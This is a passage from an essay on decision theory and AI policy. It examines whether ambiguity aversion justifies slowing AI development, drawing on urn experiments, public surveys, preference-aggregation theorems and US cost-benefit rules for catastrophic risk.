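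A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that did this or measured people's ambiguity attitudes towards the pace of AI, though one may exist. The closest results were *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), on ambiguity and dishonesty, and *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), on privacy and economic risk when people adopt personalised AI.

### Other reasons for caution

Paul Slovic, the psychologist who tested the sure-thing principle with Tversky, later studied how people judge hazards such as nuclear power and pesticides. In the 1980s he found that two factors accounted for much of the variation in these judgments. "Dread" was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, deadly and unfair in whom they hurt. "Unknown risk" was high for hazards that were new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by scientists. People's wish for strict regulation was related mainly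 to dread.

An AI takeover would presumably score high on both of Slovic's factors, dread and unfamiliarity. But if AI is like the hazards he studied, people want to regulate it mostly because they dread the outcome. Unfamiliarity also isn't quite the same as ambiguity about the odds. A new drug that has been through large trials is unfamiliar to patients, but its odds are well known.

Ambiguity aversion also depends on what people compare. Craig Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that people who priced bets on two urns side by side, one with known odds and one with unknown odds, valued the known one much more. When separate groups each saw only one urn, the difference almost disappeared. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin found in 2001 that the difference shrank but did not disappear. Pollsters usually ask about AI alone, without a known-odds alternative, so their questions may bring out little ambiguity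 aversion. The aversion could be stronger in people who have just heard experts argue about AI, because Fox and Tversky found that people also avoid a bet when they are reminded that others know more about it.

Distrust of companies is another possible explanation for public caution. *Conditional Values* (2026) describes a 2023 finding by Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway that negative attitudes to AI go with distrust of corporations, and positive ones with trust in general. Someone who distrusts AI companies may think they would release a dangerous system even if they knew exactly how dangerous it was, in which case more precise odds wouldn't reassure that person.

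*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans designed to separate some of the reasons people support slowing AI. It uses trust in government, trust in AI companies, trust in the technology and perceived risk to predict that support. Asking people how sure they were of their risk estimates would help show whether unknown odds also matter.

As the polls suggested, many people may simply expect AI to do more harm than good. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts rated 71 possible developments in AI. The public's average scores were 34.7% for risk and −5.2% for usefulness, while the experts' were 19.3% and 15.3%. The public also tended to rate riskier developments as less useful, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among the experts.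 Perhaps people have a general feeling about each development and base both judgements on it.

Fear for jobs may also have little to do with unknown odds. A truck driver who wants AI delayed because he expects to be replaced faces a likely loss, and people facing likely losses tend not to mind unknown odds.

### Justifying a preference and explaining it

A theory can justify a preference without explaining it. Suppose the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain, and a man carries an umbrella only because he thinks it brings him luck. The forecast justifies carrying the umbrella but doesn't explain why he does it. Maxmin expected utility could likewise justify the truck driver's wish to slow AI, even if he only wants to keep his job.

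A government needs to know why people are cautious about AI, because their reasons affect which policy would satisfy them. If they dislike unknown odds, research that narrows the range of estimates should reassure them, even if the best guess stays the same. If they distrust companies, they will want independent inspectors. If they fear for their jobs, a two-year delay only postpones the problem, and they may care more about wages and retraining.

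The experiments also weaken the argument that governments should be ambiguity averse because citizens are. A government that copied its citizens' attitudes would be careful about unlikely disasters but would gamble on likely ones. Hardly anyone would recommend gambling on likely disasters. Anyone who wants governments to be cautious about unknown odds therefore has to show that this caution is right, not just that it is common.

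### Whose freedom and whose risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments owe their citizens a better justification than private forecasters do. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say that someone who predicts the odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to give a reason, and that companies may find forecasts of extinction useful for their own decisions. But they argue that a liberal state shouldn't restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They think this matters most when a policy imposes heavy burdens that fall much more on some people than on others. Their example is a restriction on open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt. The people who would have used those models would have to give them up because of a speculative danger.

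An ambiguity-averse government can defend its caution by claiming only that the evidence doesn't rule out a 12% chance of losing control. Many more people could accept that than the claim that the chance is 12%. But the government must also persuade them that unknown odds call for extra caution, and a follower of Savage whose best guess is 3% can reasonably disagree. If ambiguity aversion is permitted but not required, reasonable people can reject it.

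But the same is true of expected utility, which ambiguity-averse people reject, and a government must use some rule. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a government needs a shared justification only when it restricts people, and that letting companies continue restricts nobody.

The consent argument challenges that reply. States often limit one person's freedom to protect others. If a man keeps explosives in his flat, the authorities can remove the explosives without his neighbours having to prove how likely an explosion is. He can't defend himself by saying that nobody knows the odds, because he is the one putting others in danger. AI developers may be doing the same to billions of people who never agreed to it. If the developers can't say how large the danger is, they can't show that it is small enough to impose on others.

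Taken literally, though, a duty to get everyone's consent would forbid nearly everything, including driving, which puts pedestrians at risk without their consent. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick recognised this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He thought a society could ban some actions that risk harming others, as long as it compensated the people the ban disadvantaged. A government could compensate an AI company for a delay, but it couldn't compensate a patient who died because the delay held up a treatment.

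People accept the risks of driving partly because most of them benefit from cars, the chance of an accident on any trip is small and well known, and drivers carry insurance. AI may also benefit most people, but nobody knows how large the danger is, and no insurer could pay out after human extinction. The risks of AI are therefore harder to justify than those of driving. The comparison still relies on a rough judgement of the danger, because authorities don't act on dangers they consider slight, such as a box of matches in a flat.

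The consent argument undermines the assumption that only the government has to justify itself, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is right, since patients haven't agreed to a delay either. Democracies usually let an elected legislature settle such conflicts, and people who lose the vote have to accept the result even if they had good reasons to disagree. This works less well for extinction, because a legislature in one country would be deciding for billions of people who can't vote in its elections.

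### Can a government combine its citizens' attitudes?

A government that wants to follow its citizens' attitudes to unknown odds has to combine those attitudes. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 how to do this when everyone maximises expected utility with the same probabilities. If society also maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences, it must rank policies by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

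Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2007), in *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, proved that this fails when people are ambiguity averse, even if they all have the same set of priors. To adapt their two-person example to AI, suppose a new AI system will help either Ana's industry or Ben's, and every probability from 0 to 1 is admissible. The person whose industry it helps gets a utility of 1 and the other gets 0. An older system would give each of them 0.4 for certain.

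| | New system | Older system |
|---|---|---|
| If it helps Ana's industry | Ana 1, Ben 0 | Ana 0.4, Ben 0.4 |
| If it helps Ben's industry | Ana 0, Ben 1 | Ana 0.4, Ben 0.4 |
| Lowest expected utility for each person | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average utility, whatever happens | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Ana and Ben both follow maxmin expected utility, and both prefer the older system because the new one might give them nothing. For a government that weights them equally, the new system yields an average of 0.5 whichever industry gains. The government therefore faces no ambiguity and prefers the new system even if it is as cautious as they are, but choosing it would overrule a preference that everybody shares.

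The government could instead average the values that Ana and Ben place on each system, which are 0 for the new one and 0.4 for the older one. That respects their wishes, but it means choosing the older system even though its average utility is lower whatever happens.

Gajdos and colleagues show that the problem is general. They assume that society uses the same broad kind of decision rule as its members and respects unanimous preferences, and that each person cares about some choice to which everyone else is indifferent. Under those conditions, anyone who isn't neutral towards ambiguity must either get no weight or be a dictator, whose preferences decide everything. Their result covers maxmin expected utility, and they give an example in which the smooth model fails in a similar way.

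One way out they consider is for society to judge each policy by the value it has for whoever rates it lowest. This respects unanimity, but it is unclear which other principles it satisfies, and with AI it could give the most pessimistic citizen something close to a veto. If everyone agrees on how good the outcomes are, society can instead average their preferences, even if they bet differently.

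A government has more reason to take into account unknown odds of extinction than unknown odds about who will lose work. If nobody knows which industry AI will help, some people's gains will offset others' losses, and much of the ambiguity cancels out for the country. Extinction would harm everyone, so nothing cancels out. But citizens still disagree about how much they want the benefits of AI, so they don't fully agree on how good the outcomes are.

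In the later paper *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), Danan, Gajdos and colleagues propose that society respect a shared preference only if each person would hold it under all of their admissible beliefs. Ana and Ben's preference for the older system wouldn't count, because each would prefer the new one if the chance of gaining from it were above 40%. The government could then choose the new system.

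Li's *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* (2022) proposes a related condition and shows that any planner who accepts it must be ambiguity averse. This gives governments a reason for caution other than copying the public's psychology, though a critic can reject the condition. Kurata and Nakamura's *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2026) finds that rules that try to respect people who express no opinion usually still let one person dictate the outcome. A weaker condition allows rules under which society keeps every combination of plausible priors. For AI, such rules would stop officials from dropping the 12% estimate just because most people find it too high.

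### Are policymakers ambiguity averse?

If citizens' attitudes together don't determine a single policy, officials may end up relying on their own attitudes. In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti tested 80 people from 49 countries at the United Nations climate conference in Paris in December 2015. The participants included 43 negotiators, three of whom led their delegations. Most of the others came from campaign groups or universities.

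The participants compared three urns with one that held 50 red and 50 black balls. The first would be filled with balls of a single colour, red or black, decided by a coin toss. For the second, participants knew only that two experts with excellent records disagreed, one saying that every ball was red and the other that every ball was black. The third held 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Participants chose a colour to bet on and could win €50, though only about one in 50 played for real money.

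| Compared with the 50–50 urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | Indifferent | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn filled by a coin toss | 30% | 51% | 19% |
| Urn on which two experts disagree | 51% | 29% | 20% |
| Urn with an unknown mixture | 57.5% | 27.5% | 15% |

The coin-toss urn tests whether people avoid unknown odds because they struggle with chances in two stages. It has a 50% chance of either colour, so anyone who does the arithmetic should be indifferent. Of the 46 people who avoided the unknown mixture, 22 were indifferent about the coin toss. Berger and Bosetti conclude that ambiguity aversion doesn't have to come from a calculation error. The evidence is stronger in a similar experiment with 189 students, where 93 of the 133 who avoided the unknown mixture were indifferent about the coin toss.

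The choice involving the urn with two experts most resembles an official's decision about AI. Half the participants avoided that urn even though the experts' views were perfectly balanced. An official with the same aversion might slow AI just because forecasters disagree, or keep the present pace because it feels familiar.

Participants gave up no money by choosing the 50–50 urn, since a correct bet paid €50 from any urn. The experiment therefore shows which urn they preferred, but not how much they would give up to avoid unknown odds. They were also betting for themselves, on even-odds gains, while AI policy involves an unlikely loss for everyone. The students were more ambiguity averse than the policymakers (70% against 57.5%), so experience with uncertain forecasts may make people slightly more comfortable with them. Berger and Bosetti say they can only speculate about the reasons.

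### How cost–benefit rules treat a catastrophe without a number

Government decisions depend on rules as well as officials' attitudes. In the United States, agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of proposed regulations, following guidance called Circular A-4. A catastrophe with no agreed probability is easy to leave out of such an analysis. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, found no public regulatory assessment that tried to estimate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile AI. He notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero. In the running example, treating the chance as zero guarantees that the country proceeds.

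Phillips-Robins proposes that agencies estimate catastrophic risks in numbers and also explain their reasoning in words. Under his proposal, agencies couldn't ignore a risk only because it fell below an arbitrary threshold. He rejects the precautionary principle, and he uses Friedman's argument to reject the idea of deep uncertainty. But he is wary of relying on numbers alone when the harm is enormous and its probability is tiny.

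If an agency values each life saved at $10 million, which is close to what American agencies use, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would count as a loss of $3,400 trillion. A 1% chance of that loss would count as $34 trillion, or roughly everything the country produces in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor fear this kind of arithmetic because even an unsupported 1% estimate could seem to justify stopping AI development. The $10 million figure may also mean very little when everyone could die, because it is based on how much people pay to avoid small risks.

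Instead of estimating a probability, an agency can calculate how high it would have to be to justify a policy. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which President Trump ordered back into force in January 2025, recommends this threshold analysis when officials can't quantify an important benefit. If a slowdown would cost $500 billion, then with the values above it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that AI kills all Americans by about 1 in 6,800. This threshold is far below the 9.1% in the running example, mainly because the catastrophe there is only twice as bad as controllable AI is good.

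The agency would then have to explain why it thinks a slowdown would lower the chance by at least that much, and citizens could challenge its reasons. This partly provides the public justification that Narayanan and Kapoor want, because people can agree that an effect is larger than 1 in 6,800 without agreeing on its size. But the agency would still have to show that slowing AI makes a catastrophe less likely rather than more likely.

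The agency would also have to count deaths caused by the delay at the same $10 million each. If 50,000 Americans died because treatments came later, the total cost would double to $1 trillion and the threshold would rise to about 1 in 3,400. Ambiguity aversion affects the decision only if the plausible effects of a slowdown fall on both sides of that threshold. In that case, the agency would have to say how much weight it gave to the worse effects.
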